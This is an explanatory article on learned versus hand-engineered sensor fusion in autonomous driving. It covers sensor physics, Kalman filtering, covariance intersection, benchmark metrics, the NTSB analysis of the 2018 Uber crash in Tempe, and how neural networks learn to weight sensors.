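# Learned and hand-engineered sensor fusion in autonomous driving

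## What sensor fusion does and where the weights are set

Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors into one estimate of what surrounds a vehicle. Self-driving cars carry up to three types of sensor: cameras, lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) and radar (which measures it with radio waves). Research papers call a sensor type a "modality". Data from different sensors often conflict. At night, a camera image may show nothing where the lidar has returned a cluster of points, and the software has to choose one answer before the car can brake or drive on. A sensor's weight is how much its data count in that answer.

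Before deep learning spread, engineers set the weights by hand, using rules and models of each sensor's error. Mustajbasic (2026), in *Learning-Based Sensor Fusion for 3D Scene Understanding in ADAS and AD*, describes this practice as interpretable and strong in restricted settings, but often brittle when conditions vary. Researchers now more often train a neural network to combine the sensor data. *A Review of Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving* (2025) calls deep learning the dominant approach and lists poor interpretability and sensitivity to sensor failure among its drawbacks.

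### What each sensor measures and how it fails

Cameras capture detailed colour and texture, which makes them the best of the three sensors for reading a sign or telling a pedestrian from a post. Projecting the scene onto a flat image discards depth, so software has to infer distances. Darkness, direct sun, bad weather and fast motion all degrade the image.

A lidar emits laser pulses and times their echoes. Each echo gives one point in space, and the points from a full sweep form a "point cloud". *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) describes research cars whose lidar has 32 beams, sweeps the scene 20 times a second and locates points to within about 2 centimetres, out to 70 metres. Because a lidar supplies its own light, it works almost as well at night as during the day.

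Fog and rain affect lidar differently. Srivastav and Mandal (2023), in *Radars for Autonomous Driving*, modelled the loss of signal over 200 metres. Fog weakened the lidar signal heavily, which they attributed to droplets close in size to the laser's wavelength. Raindrops are larger and further apart, and rain weakened the lidar signal only a little, less than it weakened radar. But rain also produces spurious points where the laser bounces off the drops. Paek, Kong and Wijaya (2022), in *K-Radar*, drove through a Korean winter and found that sleet froze into a layer of frost on the front of the lidar, and that five minutes of heavy snow could cover it. Dark paint can also reduce the number of points a lidar records. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022) shows two cars side by side on a rainy day, a white one with a normal number of points and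 a black one with almost none.

Automotive radar uses waves about 4 millimetres long, which pass through fog almost undisturbed. The delay of an echo gives the range, and the change in range over successive pulses gives the radial velocity, the speed of an object towards or away from the car. Radar is weakest at measuring direction, because it works out angles from small differences in arrival time across a row of antennas, and a car-sized unit has room for only a short row. Srivastav and Mandal report that angular resolution is generally coarser than 1 degree, and is 4 degrees in the short-range mode of older units. At 50 metres, 1 degree spans about 0.9 metres and 4 degrees about 3.5 metres, roughly the width of a traffic lane. Pedestrians return only a small echo. Nearby surfaces also act as mirrors at this wavelength, so an echo may bounce off a wall and produce a "ghost", an apparent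 object where there is none.

### Three places to combine the data

A self-driving car's software works in stages. Detection turns sensor data into a list of objects, each with a class, position and size. Tracking links detections over time into one path per object. Planning chooses what the car should do, and control carries it out. Fusion can combine raw sensor data, features (the internal numbers a neural network computes on the way to a detection), or finished lists of objects.

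Wei, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors*, write all three versions with the same functions. Let D₁ to Dₘ be the raw data of m sensors, E an encoder that turns data into features, H a decoder that turns features into output such as objects, and G the function that fuses. The final result Z is then:

- raw data: Z = H(E(G(D₁, …, Dₘ)))
- features: Z = H(G(E(D₁), …, E(Dₘ)))
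- object lists: Z = G(H(E(D₁)), …, H(E(Dₘ)))

Only the position of G changes. Fusing raw data keeps every detail, but it requires the sensors' readings to line up exactly, which is difficult because the sensors sit at different points on the car. Mustajbasic describes a lidar beam that passes over a pedestrian whom the camera shows clearly. Software that pairs the two readings may then give the pedestrian's pixels the distance of whatever is behind the pedestrian.

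Feature-level fusion is the most widely used kind today, according to Wei and colleagues. It combines features from different sensors in a common space, often a bird's-eye-view (BEV) grid, which is a map of the scene from above, divided into cells. Lidar points can be placed in the cells directly. Image features have no depth, so in one common method the network estimates a range of likely distances along each pixel's line of sight and spreads the features over the cells accordingly.

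In object-level (or "late") fusion, each sensor has its own complete detector, and a last step merges their lists of detected objects. Srivastav and Mandal attribute its early popularity to convenience, because a team could replace one sensor's detector without changing the others. If one sensor fails, the other detectors still work. However, each detector discards most of its sensor's data before the merge.

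### One pedestrian at night

Suppose a pedestrian in dark clothes stands 30 metres ahead, just outside the headlight beam. The figures that follow are invented but plausible.

Under object-level fusion, the camera's detector outputs a pedestrian at 32 metres, with a typical error of 2 metres and a confidence of 0.4. The lidar's detector outputs a person-sized object at 30 metres, with a typical error of 0.2 metres. The combining step first has to establish that both entries refer to the same person. It can then average the distances. The usual rule weights each distance by one over its squared error, which is also the core of a Kalman filter. That gives 0.25 for the camera and 25 for the lidar, or about 1% and 99%, and a fused distance of 30.02 metres. An engineer can read these weights and trace them to the two error figures. The weights also depend on the quantity being estimated. For the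 pedestrian's velocity towards the car, the radar would get most of the weight.

The decision whether to report a pedestrian at all is separate and has its own weights. A rule might require two detectors to agree, or the sum of their confidences to pass a threshold. If the camera's detector drops everything below a confidence of 0.5, the faint silhouette never reaches the combining step, so changing the weights can't recover it. Srivastav and Mandal list objects with weak or partial signals in several sensors as a typical difficulty of object-level fusion.

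Feature-level fusion combines camera and lidar features before detecting objects. One network converts the silhouette in the image into weak features in the grid cells around 30 metres away, and another adds lidar features to the same cells. A third network takes both sets of features as input and outputs either a pedestrian or nothing. It can detect a pedestrian even when the evidence from each sensor is too weak on its own.

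The camera's weight is much harder to locate. In the simplest design, the network stacks the two sets of features and passes them through more layers, so the weight is spread over thousands of trained coefficients and its effect changes from scene to scene. An engineer can measure it only from outside, by blacking out the image and recording how much the output changes, a quantity called the system's sensor reliance.

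Some networks compute an explicit number. *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) presents a design with a coefficient between 0 and 1 that mixes two versions of the image features, one placed on the grid using lidar and one placed without it. Zhang and colleagues warn that the coefficient is not a calibrated estimate of the lidar's reliability and does not cap the lidar's influence, since the lidar's own features enter later by a separate route. The network computes the coefficient once for the whole scene, from lidar features only. In the case of the pedestrian at night, the coefficient does not change, because darkness degrades the image but not the lidar data. Any cut in the camera's weight has to come from a later part of the network, which rescales camera and lidar features cell by cell.

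### Learned detectors and learned combining

A system with hand-engineered fusion usually still uses neural networks. In the object-level example, both detectors would today almost certainly be networks. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* describes late fusion as running independent perception models and then merging their boxes in a post-processing step. Engineers write only that last step by hand. In the notation above, the dispute is only about G, and whether people choose its rules and error models or training sets its parameters. Both kinds of fusion have a problem if the camera detector misses people in the dark.

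Arguments about fusion often conflate three separate questions: which sensors a car should carry, at what level to fuse their data, and who sets the weights. Answering one does not settle the others. A car that carries only six cameras still needs software to reconcile their overlapping views. Object-level fusion can be learned. Srivastav and Mandal describe a trained "associator" that merges object lists and might, for instance, give more weight to lidar and camera for an object's shape and to radar for its velocity. Feature-level fusion can use weights set by a written rule. Zhang and colleagues tried this as a control, replacing their learned coefficient with formulas based on the number, density or angular coverage of the lidar points. The learned coefficient gave better detection under all five sensor failures they simulated, though the test favored it because the rest of the network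 had been trained with it.

The level of fusion is still usually linked to whether the weights are hand-engineered or learned, for a practical reason. Object lists give positions in metres and velocities in metres per second, so an engineer can measure a sensor's typical error in those units. Features have no units, and nobody knows what a hand-written error model for them would look like.

### How researchers score detection

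Precision is the share of reported objects that are real, and recall is the share of real objects that the system reports. If there are 100 pedestrians on a road and a detector reports 90, of which 80 are real, precision is 0.89 and recall is 0.80. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.84 in this example.

Counting a report as correct requires a rule for matching it to a real object. The common rule uses intersection over union (IoU), which is the volume that the reported and true boxes share, divided by the total volume they cover. The same position error lowers IoU more for small objects. A box 0.6 metres wide that sits 0.6 metres to one side of a pedestrian of the same width has an IoU of zero, while the same error along the length of a 4.5-metre car leaves an IoU of 0.76. Caesar and colleagues therefore match by the distance between centres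 on the ground instead.

Detectors give each object a confidence score, and lowering the confidence threshold raises recall but usually lowers precision. Average precision (AP) is the area under the resulting precision-recall curve. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over object classes and, in nuScenes, also over four matching distances of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres. A box nearly 4 metres away from a pedestrian can therefore still count as a match at the largest distance, which limits mAP as evidence of safety.

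The nuScenes Detection Score (NDS) adds the quality of the boxes. It takes five average errors, in position, size, orientation, velocity and attributes (such as whether a person is sitting or standing), and computes

NDS = (5 × mAP + Σ (1 − min(1, error))) / 10.

Caesar and colleagues compared a lidar detector and a camera detector with almost the same mAP (30.5% and 30.4%) but different NDS (45.3% and 38.4%). Much of the NDS gap comes from velocity, where the camera detector scored zero because its mean error, 1.55 metres per second, exceeded 1. The detectors' AP also differed widely by class. The lidar detector did better on pedestrians (59.7% against 37.0%), and the camera detector did better on bicycles (24.5% against 1.1%), partly because thin frames return few lidar points and partly because the camera detector's training gave extra attention to rare classes. A single weight per sensor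 would therefore not suit both classes.

### The main datasets

The nuScenes dataset contains 1,000 scenes from Boston and Singapore, each 20 seconds long and recorded with six cameras, five radars and one lidar. Rain accounts for 19.4% of the labelled frames and night for 11.6%; there is no snow. Annotators labelled an object only if at least one lidar or radar point fell on it, so a pedestrian visible only to the cameras does not count in the score.

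K-Radar contains 35,000 frames from South Korea, with fog, rain, sleet and snow among them. Paek and colleagues trained a radar network and a lidar network of similar structure on it to detect ordinary cars, and counted a match at an IoU of 0.3. The AP for three-dimensional boxes, in percent, was:

| Weather | Radar | Lidar |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 49.9 | 52.3 |
| Fog | 52.8 | 42.2 |
| Rain | 42.0 | 44.5 |
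| Sleet | 41.5 | 22.7 |
| Light snow | 50.6 | 40.6 |
| Heavy snow | 44.5 | 29.7 |

The lidar performs well in rain but very poorly in sleet, as the physics suggests. Comparing weather conditions down a column is less reliable than comparing sensors along a row, because all the clear-weather recordings come from one region and all the fog, rain, sleet and snow recordings from another. Comparisons along a row may still favor the radar, because annotators used the radar image to place the boxes where snow had wiped out the lidar points. Each kind of weather also appears in both the training and the test data, so the table shows performance only in kinds of weather the networks were trained on.

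Two further test sets add artificial corruptions to nuScenes data. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* introduced nuScenes-R, which simulates seven faults one at a time, including a narrowed lidar field of view, dirt on a camera lens and frozen frames. It also proposed that when one sensor fails, a fuser should do no worse than a system built on the other sensor alone. Dong, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving*, introduced nuScenes-C, which has 27 corruptions, such as fog, snow, sensor noise and misalignment, at five severities each. They concede that simulated weather differs from real weather, but report that detectors behaved consistently on the two.

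Scores on nuScenes-C are comparable only if they use the same corruptions, because the name refers to more than one set. Researchers still use the set with 27 corruptions, for instance in *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026). *Improving Batch Normalization with TTA for Robust Object Detection in Self-Driving* (2024) describes a nuScenes-C with six corruptions at three severities, and Zhang and colleagues report nuScenes-C results for night, which is not among Dong and colleagues' four weather corruptions.

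## The case for fusion rules written by engineers

Engineers usually write fusion rules for lists of objects. Their standard tool is the Kalman filter, an algorithm that continually estimates an object's position and motion, along with the expected error in those estimates. Osterburg, Albers and colleagues (2025) describe it in *HiLO* as the dominant method for object-level fusion and compare a learned replacement with it.

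The main argument for fusion rules written by engineers is that people can explain and check them. If a car brakes for something that isn't there, an engineer can look up which sensor reported it, how much weight the system gave that report, and which rule let it through. This is less useful if the error figures in the rules are wrong, or if nobody has worked out what the rules do in combination.

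### From detections to tracks

The filter stores each object as a track, with a state x, such as position, heading and speed, and a covariance P, which gives the size and shape of the state's likely error. For a single quantity, the covariance is the variance, the square of the typical error. *Multi-Modal Sensor Fusion and Object Tracking for Autonomous Racing* (Karle, Fent and colleagues, 2023) describes a complete system of this kind, which a team from the Technical University of Munich ran in a driverless race car at up to 270 km/h.

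The cycle starts with a prediction, which moves every track forward in time (100 times a second in the Munich system):

- x⁻ = f(x)
- P⁻ = F P Fᵀ + Q

Here f is a model of motion, F is its linear approximation, and Q is the uncertainty that builds up because real cars brake and swerve. The Munich model assumes the other car keeps a constant speed and rate of turn.

When a detector delivers a detection z, the software has to decide which track it belongs to. It computes what the sensor should have measured if the prediction were right, h(x⁻), and compares:

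- y = z − h(x⁻)
- S = H P⁻ Hᵀ + R
- d² = yᵀ S⁻¹ y

R is the covariance of the sensor's error, and H, the linear approximation of h, converts the track's covariance into the sensor's units. Adding R to the converted covariance gives S, the expected spread of y. The Mahalanobis distance, d, measures a gap relative to its expected size. A gap of 4 metres is unremarkable if both estimates are good to 5 metres, but much larger than expected if both are good to 20 centimetres. In the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) match each measurement to the candidate with the smallest d². Karle and colleagues instead use plain distance in metres and find the set of pairs with the smallest total distance.

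Even the smallest distance may be large, so Gammelli and colleagues add a validation gate. If the smallest d² exceeds a threshold, the software treats the measurement as unmatched and leaves it out of the update. The threshold usually comes from the chi-squared distribution, which describes how d² varies by chance. For one measured quantity, 95% of correct pairings have a d² below 3.84. That holds only if the errors are Gaussian and the filter is well calibrated, and *Progress-Based Fault Detection and Health-Aware Task Allocation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) states both conditions for the same formula.

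A detection that passes the gate updates the track:

- K = P⁻ Hᵀ S⁻¹
- x = x⁻ + K y
- P = (I − K H) P⁻

The weight K is the Kalman gain. For a single quantity that the sensor measures directly, it equals the track's variance divided by the sum of the track's and the measurement's variances. The estimate moves almost all the way to the new measurement when K is near 1 and barely moves when K is near 0.

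The last step creates and deletes tracks. In the Munich system, an unmatched detection starts a new track with a counter. Each later match raises the counter by an amount the engineers chose for each detector, and each miss lowers it by 1. The track ends when the counter reaches zero. The counter can't go above 25, so an object disappears from the list within about 2 seconds of its last match, however long the system had followed it.

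### A car at 50 metres or 46

Suppose a camera's detector puts the car ahead at 50 metres with a variance of 25, or a typical error of 5 metres. A radar puts it at 46 metres with a variance of 1. The camera's figure is the track, and the radar's is the new detection. The expected spread S is 25 + 1 = 26, and d² is 4² / 26, or about 0.62, so the pair passes the gate. The gain is 25/26, or about 0.96, so the camera's weight is about 0.04. The fused range is 46.15 metres, with a variance of 0.96.

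Other radar readings give different results:

| Radar range | d² | Gate at 3.84 | Range after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46 m | 0.62 | passes | 46.15 m |
| 42 m | 2.5 | passes | 42.3 m |
| 20 m | 34.6 | rejects | 50 m |

If the reading at 20 metres is a ghost echo, the gate keeps it from corrupting the real car's track but doesn't remove it. An unmatched detection starts its own track, so if the echo persists, the planner will receive a second car that does not exist. Betz, Betz and colleagues (2023), in *TUM autonomous motorsport*, had this problem with reflections from the pit wall. They solved it with another written rule, which deletes every object outside the mapped boundaries of the racetrack. That rule works on a closed circuit, but on a street it would delete pedestrians who are about to step into the road.

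The reading at 42 metres does more damage. If the car is really at 46 metres, the radar is wrong by four times its stated error, but the camera's estimate is so uncertain that the gate accepts any radar range between about 40 and 60 metres. The estimate moves to 42.3 metres and its variance falls to 0.96, exactly as they would if the reading were correct. If the radar then recovers and reports 46 metres, the gap is 3.7 metres. With no change in the distance between the cars and no uncertainty added by the prediction step, S is only 1.96 and d² is about 6.9, so the gate rejects the correct reading. A process noise Q of about 1.6 or more between the two readings would make the gate accept it.

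Engineers must also choose the gate's width. *FusionCore* (2026) describes a filter that estimates a robot's own position and has a separate limit for each kind of measurement. The limit for heading is 10.83, which admits 99.9% of good readings of a single quantity, while the limit for wheel speed admits 99%. All inertial measurements share one limit, even though some contain more quantities than others, because tuning each separately would have made the filter more fragile. In the example of the two cars, a limit of 10.83 would admit radar ranges from about 33 to 67 metres. A narrower gate rejects more good readings. A 95% gate rejects one in twenty, or one every second for a radar that reports 20 times a second. This does little harm because the track continues on its prediction.

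### What engineers gain from writing the rules down

Engineers can check the two variances behind the radar's weight, 25 and 1, against measurements. Karle and colleagues did so without knowing the other cars' true positions. In a well-tuned filter, the differences y average zero and spread as widely as the stated sensor error implies. On recordings from a race in Las Vegas, the differences along the direction of travel averaged −0.08 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.73 metres. The method needed no labelled data, which mattered to the team because no labelled lidar recordings of such race cars existed before its first track tests.

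Guesses are also open to inspection. Neither the lidar nor the radar measured the other car's heading, so the Munich engineers entered the direction of the track's centreline as if it were a measurement. They gave it a large stated error, so anyone who reads the configuration can see how little weight the guess carries. The filter then corrected the guess within a few updates.

A second advantage is that fusion continues when a sensor fails. Prediction runs on its own clock, and an update happens only when a detection arrives and matches a tracked object. A radar that stops transmitting therefore stops contributing, and the remaining sensors determine the estimate without special instructions or retraining. Betz and colleagues used this independence during development. They ran early tests with basic detectors and added better ones as data became available, until four detectors fed the fusion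 step. One was a simple geometric method that groups nearby lidar points. The team kept it because its lidar network had been trained only on race cars and could not detect debris.

A blinded sensor is harder to handle than one that stops sending data. A lidar covered in frost may keep sending empty object lists. Under the Munich counter rule, a missing list has no effect, but an empty list counts as a miss for every track. The preset counter values determine whether matches from the radar and camera outweigh those misses.

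The third advantage is that engineers can test the parts one at a time. Karle and colleagues replayed the Las Vegas recordings with one sensor, and then with one threshold changed. They scored precision by track, counting a track as a false positive if it was a ghost or a real car that the system followed briefly and lost. Precision was 0.59 with lidar alone, 0.32 with radar alone and 0.50 with both. Adding radar therefore produced more false tracks, which the team accepted in return for earlier detection and a direct measurement of speed.

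The thresholds mattered even more. Shrinking the maximum matching distance to 1 metre cut precision from 0.50 to 0.13, and lowering the counter's ceiling from 25 to 6 cut it to 0.38. An engineer can read such results from a table and choose accordingly. They also show that the output depends heavily on a few numbers, which the Munich team picked by hand for an oval track with one opponent. On a city street, no single matching distance suits both a truck and two pedestrians walking side by side.

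### When the stated errors are wrong

The Kalman filter's weighting minimizes the expected squared error when combining two independent Gaussian estimates with correct variances. Li (2026) proves this in *State Estimation*, then spends much of a chapter on what happens when these conditions fail.

If a knock to the radar's mounting raises its typical error from 1 metre to 5 and nobody updates its variance in R, the radar keeps its weight of 0.96. The fused range then has a typical error of about 4.8 metres, while the filter reports just under 1 metre. With the correct variances, the two sensors would have equal weight and the error would be about 3.5 metres. The loss of accuracy is moderate, but the reported error is too small by a factor of five, and the planner uses it to decide how much room to leave.

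Engineers can detect some of this by monitoring the average of d², which should be 1 for a single quantity if all the variances are right. In the example, it would be about 1.9 before any gating. A monitor would detect the difference after enough readings, but it could not identify which of the two sensors had gone wrong.

Engineers can also write rules that vary R, the stated measurement error. Karle and colleagues describe work by Andert and colleagues, who computed the expected error from an object's distance and angle and reported a 42% improvement in tests with one-tenth-scale vehicles. A similar rule could raise the lidar's stated error in sleet, but engineers would have to anticipate sleet, measure the error in it, and give the car a way to recognise it.

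### When two sensors share an error

The filter also assumes that the errors it combines are independent. Li gives an extreme example in which the same estimate enters the filter twice, as if from two sources, and the calculated variance halves without any new information. The problem is worse when two estimators repeatedly exchange results. After five exchanges, one of them calculates a variance one thirteenth of the original, and this tends to zero as the exchanges continue.

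Partial versions of this happen inside one car. The car uses the same estimate of its position and heading to place camera and radar detections on a shared map, so an error in that estimate shifts both in the same direction. Separate trackers for each sensor usually share a motion model, so they make the same mistake when another driver brakes hard. Fog also weakens both camera and lidar.

If engineers know the correlation, they can put it into the formula. If they don't, the established remedy is covariance intersection. It combines two estimates, x₁ with covariance P₁ and x₂ with covariance P₂, as follows:

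- P⁻¹ = w P₁⁻¹ + (1 − w) P₂⁻¹
- x = P (w P₁⁻¹ x₁ + (1 − w) P₂⁻¹ x₂)

The number w lies between 0 and 1, and engineers usually have the software choose the value that makes P smallest. Ordinary fusion uses the same formula but replaces both w and 1 − w with 1, so it counts each source's information in full. Because the weights in covariance intersection add up to 1, its stated error is never too small, whatever the correlation or the value of w, provided neither input understated its own error. That condition means it can't correct for a wrong R.

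*Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) has the simplest example, two estimates of one quantity, each with a variance of 1. Ordinary fusion gives a combined variance of 0.5, and covariance intersection gives 1. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the true variance of the estimates' average is 0.9, so ordinary fusion is far too confident and covariance intersection is slightly too cautious. *Federated Calibration of Motion Uncertainty for UAV Tracking in Multi-Operator ISAC Systems* (2026) reports a simulation of the same effect in drone tracking. As the correlation between two tracks rose, ordinary fusion's 95% confidence region contained the true position less and less often. Covariance intersection stayed cautious throughout, as did a plain average of the two tracks and their covariances.

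This caution can discard useful information. For a single quantity, the best w gives all the weight to the better source, so in the example of the two cars the method would return the radar's 46 metres and discard the camera's estimate. It is more useful when the sensors have different strengths. Suppose the camera has a variance of 25 in range and 0.25 sideways, and the radar has 1 in range and 4 sideways. Covariance intersection then gives variances of about 1.9 and 0.5, where ordinary fusion would give 0.96 and 0.24. If the errors are independent, the engineer has given up half of the available information without any benefit.

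Li calls the plain method pessimistic for this reason and recommends a refinement, the split covariance intersection filter. This filter divides each covariance into a part that other sources may share and a part known to be independent, and inflates only the first. Someone must still decide how much of a radar's error belongs in each part.

### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving software struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, outside a crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), with more technical detail in its *Vehicle Automation Report*. The car had a lidar, eight radars and a ring of cameras, and the software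 reported no sensor fault during the trip. The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact.

Unlike the filter described above, Uber's combining step used a "prioritization schema" that, according to the NTSB, favoured certain tracking methods over others and recent observations over older ones. The software then gave each object a class, which determined the object's presumed goal. It generally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. It assigned no goal to an object classed as "other" and treated it as stationary. It also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, but it could predict their path from their measured motion as long as it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

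One further rule turned out to be critical. Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions to predict its path. The NTSB timeline shows the result:

| Seconds before impact | Class and source | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle (radar) | none |
| 5.2 | other (lidar) | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle (lidar) | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle (lidar) | along the lane to the left of the car |
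| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other (lidar) | alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle (lidar) | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle (lidar) | along the left lane |
| 1.5 | other (lidar) | stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | bicycle (lidar) | in the car's lane, fully in its way |

The woman was walking across the road the whole time. The radar estimated her speed when it first detected her, but 0.4 seconds later the software treated the lidar's detection as a new object with no history or velocity. Each time the software reclassified her after that, it discarded the history it had built up, and it never predicted that she would cross.

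At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around a stationary object. At 1.2 seconds that plan no longer worked, and avoiding a collision would have required braking harder than the software's limit. For such emergencies Uber had written a rule called action suppression, which held back braking for one second while the software checked the hazard or the human operator took over. Uber told the NTSB it was concerned that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. The operator received no alert when the delay began. When it ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, a collision was unavoidable, and the software was designed not to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. It sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

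The NTSB speeds allow a rough estimate of how much harm each rule did. The software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared, and could increase its braking by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second. Within those limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop from 44.6 mph, so a correct prediction up to about 2.1 seconds before impact would have let it stop in time. Braking immediately at 1.2 seconds before impact would probably have lowered the impact speed only to between 30 and 35 mph. Discarding the tracking history therefore did more harm than suppressing braking for one second, though the suppression would have mattered more in a car that was free to brake hard at once.

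Uber's engineers had made the use of an object's past depend on the system's least stable output, the object's class label. The fault lay in that choice, not in how the sensors' errors translated into weights. In the Munich tracker, an object's state contains no class and matching uses distance alone, so a change of label would not affect the velocity.

Fusion and tracking were only part of what went wrong. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The operator was streaming a television show on a phone and looked down for most of the last six seconds before the crash. The agency listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against their inattention as contributing causes, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired and Arizona's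 insufficient oversight of testing as contributing causes.

Uber disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever Uber's own software was driving, partly because Volvo's radars and Uber's used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's path, assuming ideal sensors. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

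This case gives considerable support to critics of hand-written rules. Each of Uber's rules has a plausible reason. A vehicle's past motion may be a poor guide if the object turns out to be a bicycle, and needless emergency stops are dangerous in traffic. The rules failed in combination, when the system kept reclassifying an object that was moving sideways. Engineers have more such combinations to consider as they add rules. Uber could inspect all of its rules, and its test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, yet the company put the software on the road with the flaw in it.

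Defenders of hand-written rules can point out that investigators identified the rule that discarded an object's earlier positions when its class changed and the rule that delayed braking, and that Uber changed both before it resumed testing in December 2018. The revised software keeps those positions and brakes even when it can only soften a crash. Uber told the NTSB that removing the braking delay had not increased false alarms, although its cars were by then driving no faster than 25 mph. Uber also replayed the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of the software and reported that it classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it. That version included other changes, so the replay doesn't isolate the effect of keeping the earlier positions.

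The NTSB's timeline records every change of class. The NTSB attributes the failure to recognise a pedestrian to a design that made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk, but it doesn't explain why the classifier labelled the lidar data a vehicle at 3.9 seconds and a bicycle at 2.6.

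## The case for weights learned from data

Uber's rules failed in a combination that its engineers had not worked out. In learned fusion, engineers choose a neural network's structure and training data, and training sets the coefficients that determine how much each sensor counts. The network can then weight the camera differently for a nearby cyclist than for a truck in fog, even if no engineer listed those cases.

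How well learned weighting works depends partly on how the network computes its weights. Some networks have no identifiable weight, while others calculate one for every patch of road or every pixel of an image.

### Concatenation and convolution

*BEVFusion* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) combines six cameras and a lidar on a bird's-eye-view grid. The network spreads each camera feature over 118 possible distances, half a metre apart, in proportion to their estimated probability. This produces roughly 2 million points, whose features the network then sums within each grid cell.

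The next step is concatenation, which joins the two lists of numbers for each cell end to end. A convolution then multiplies the joined list, and those of the neighbouring cells, by trained coefficients. Leaving out the neighbours and using a common way of cutting off negative values, the output for one cell is

f = max(0, A c + B l + b)

where c is the list of camera features, l is the list of lidar features, and A, B and b come from training. It is tempting to read A as the camera's weight. But doubling every camera feature and halving A would leave the output unchanged, so the size of A does not measure how much the camera counts. Several more layers follow, each with coefficients of its own.

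For example, suppose c and l are single numbers, A and B are both 1, and b is −1. If the camera and the lidar each supply 0.6, f is 0.2, which later layers can use. Two separate detectors with thresholds of 0.7 would both have dropped the object before their outputs were combined. If one sensor supplies 0.6 and the other supplies nothing, f is 0. The camera's influence also depends on the lidar, because a small change in c changes f when c and l add up to more than 1 but has no effect when they add up to less.

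Distances estimated from an image are often wrong, so camera features may land a cell or two away from the lidar features of the same object. Liu and colleagues also rely on the convolutions, which take in neighbouring cells, to learn to compensate for the offset.

Liang, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *BEVFusion*, a separate paper with the same title, tested a similar design with three different lidar networks. The scores are mAP on nuScenes, in percent:

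| Lidar network | Camera alone | Lidar alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 22.9 | 35.1 | 53.5 |
| CenterPoint | 27.1 | 57.1 | 64.2 |
| TransFusion-L | 22.7 | 64.9 | 67.9 |

Adding the camera helped in every case, but by only 3 points with the strongest lidar network, compared with 18 with the weakest. Some of the gain may come from extra training, because the fused networks started from already trained single-sensor networks and trained for nine more passes through the data.

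### How training sets the weights

During training, the network processes labelled scenes, and a loss function turns its errors into a single number, L. Missed objects, false objects and badly placed boxes all raise L. For each coefficient w, the training software calculates how L would change if w changed slightly, and moves w a small step in the direction that lowers L:

w ← w − η ∂L/∂w

The constant η sets the step size. An ordinary detection loss has no term for sensor reliability, so training shifts the coefficients toward the lidar only to the extent that this reduces errors on the training scenes.

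Suppose a model learns a single weight, w, and estimates the distance to a car as w times the camera's estimate plus (1 − w) times the lidar's. In this invented example, the camera's typical error is 2 metres and the lidar's is 0.2 metres, rising to 6 metres in the 5% of training scenes in which frost covers the lidar. Over all the scenes, the lidar's mean squared error is 0.95 × 0.04 + 0.05 × 36, or 1.838, and the camera's is 4. If the errors are independent and average zero, the loss is lowest at w = 1.838 / (4 + 1.838), or about 0.31.

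That weight suits neither condition. A clean lidar calls for a camera weight of 0.01, and a frosted one for 0.90. The table compares three outcomes of training:

| What the network learned | Camera weight | Typical error, clean lidar | Typical error, frosted lidar |
|---|---|---|---|
| One weight, frost in 5% of training scenes | 0.31 | 0.64 m | 4.2 m |
| One weight, no frost in training | 0.01 | 0.20 m | 5.9 m |
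| A weight that depends on the scene, frost in 5% of training scenes | 0.01 or 0.90 | 0.20 m | 1.9 m |

The bottom row shows the result that advocates of learned fusion hope for. If frost leaves a recognisable trace in the features, the network can learn to respond to it from enough frosted scenes with correct boxes, without a rule or label for frost. The middle row shows the risk of training without frost. Nothing in the loss then discourages the network from relying almost completely on the lidar, and the fused estimate is much worse than the camera's own.

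### Cross-attention

Cross-attention computes new weights for each place or object. The network has a query q, a list of numbers that represents what it is looking for. From each sensor's features it computes a key, k, to compare with the query, and a value, v, to pass on. For sensor s:

- score: zₛ = q · kₛ / √d
- weight: aₛ = exp(zₛ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)
- output: Σₛ aₛ vₛ

Here d is the length of the query and the sum over j covers all the sensors. The second line is the softmax function, which turns any set of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. If the lidar scores 2 and the camera 0, the exponentials are 7.39 and 1, and the weights are 7.39/8.39 and 1/8.39, or 0.88 and 0.12.

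Training sets the coefficients that produce the keys and values, but the weights depend on the current sensor data. A frosted lidar produces different features and therefore a different key. If relying on such features increased the loss during training, that key should match the query poorly and receive a low weight.

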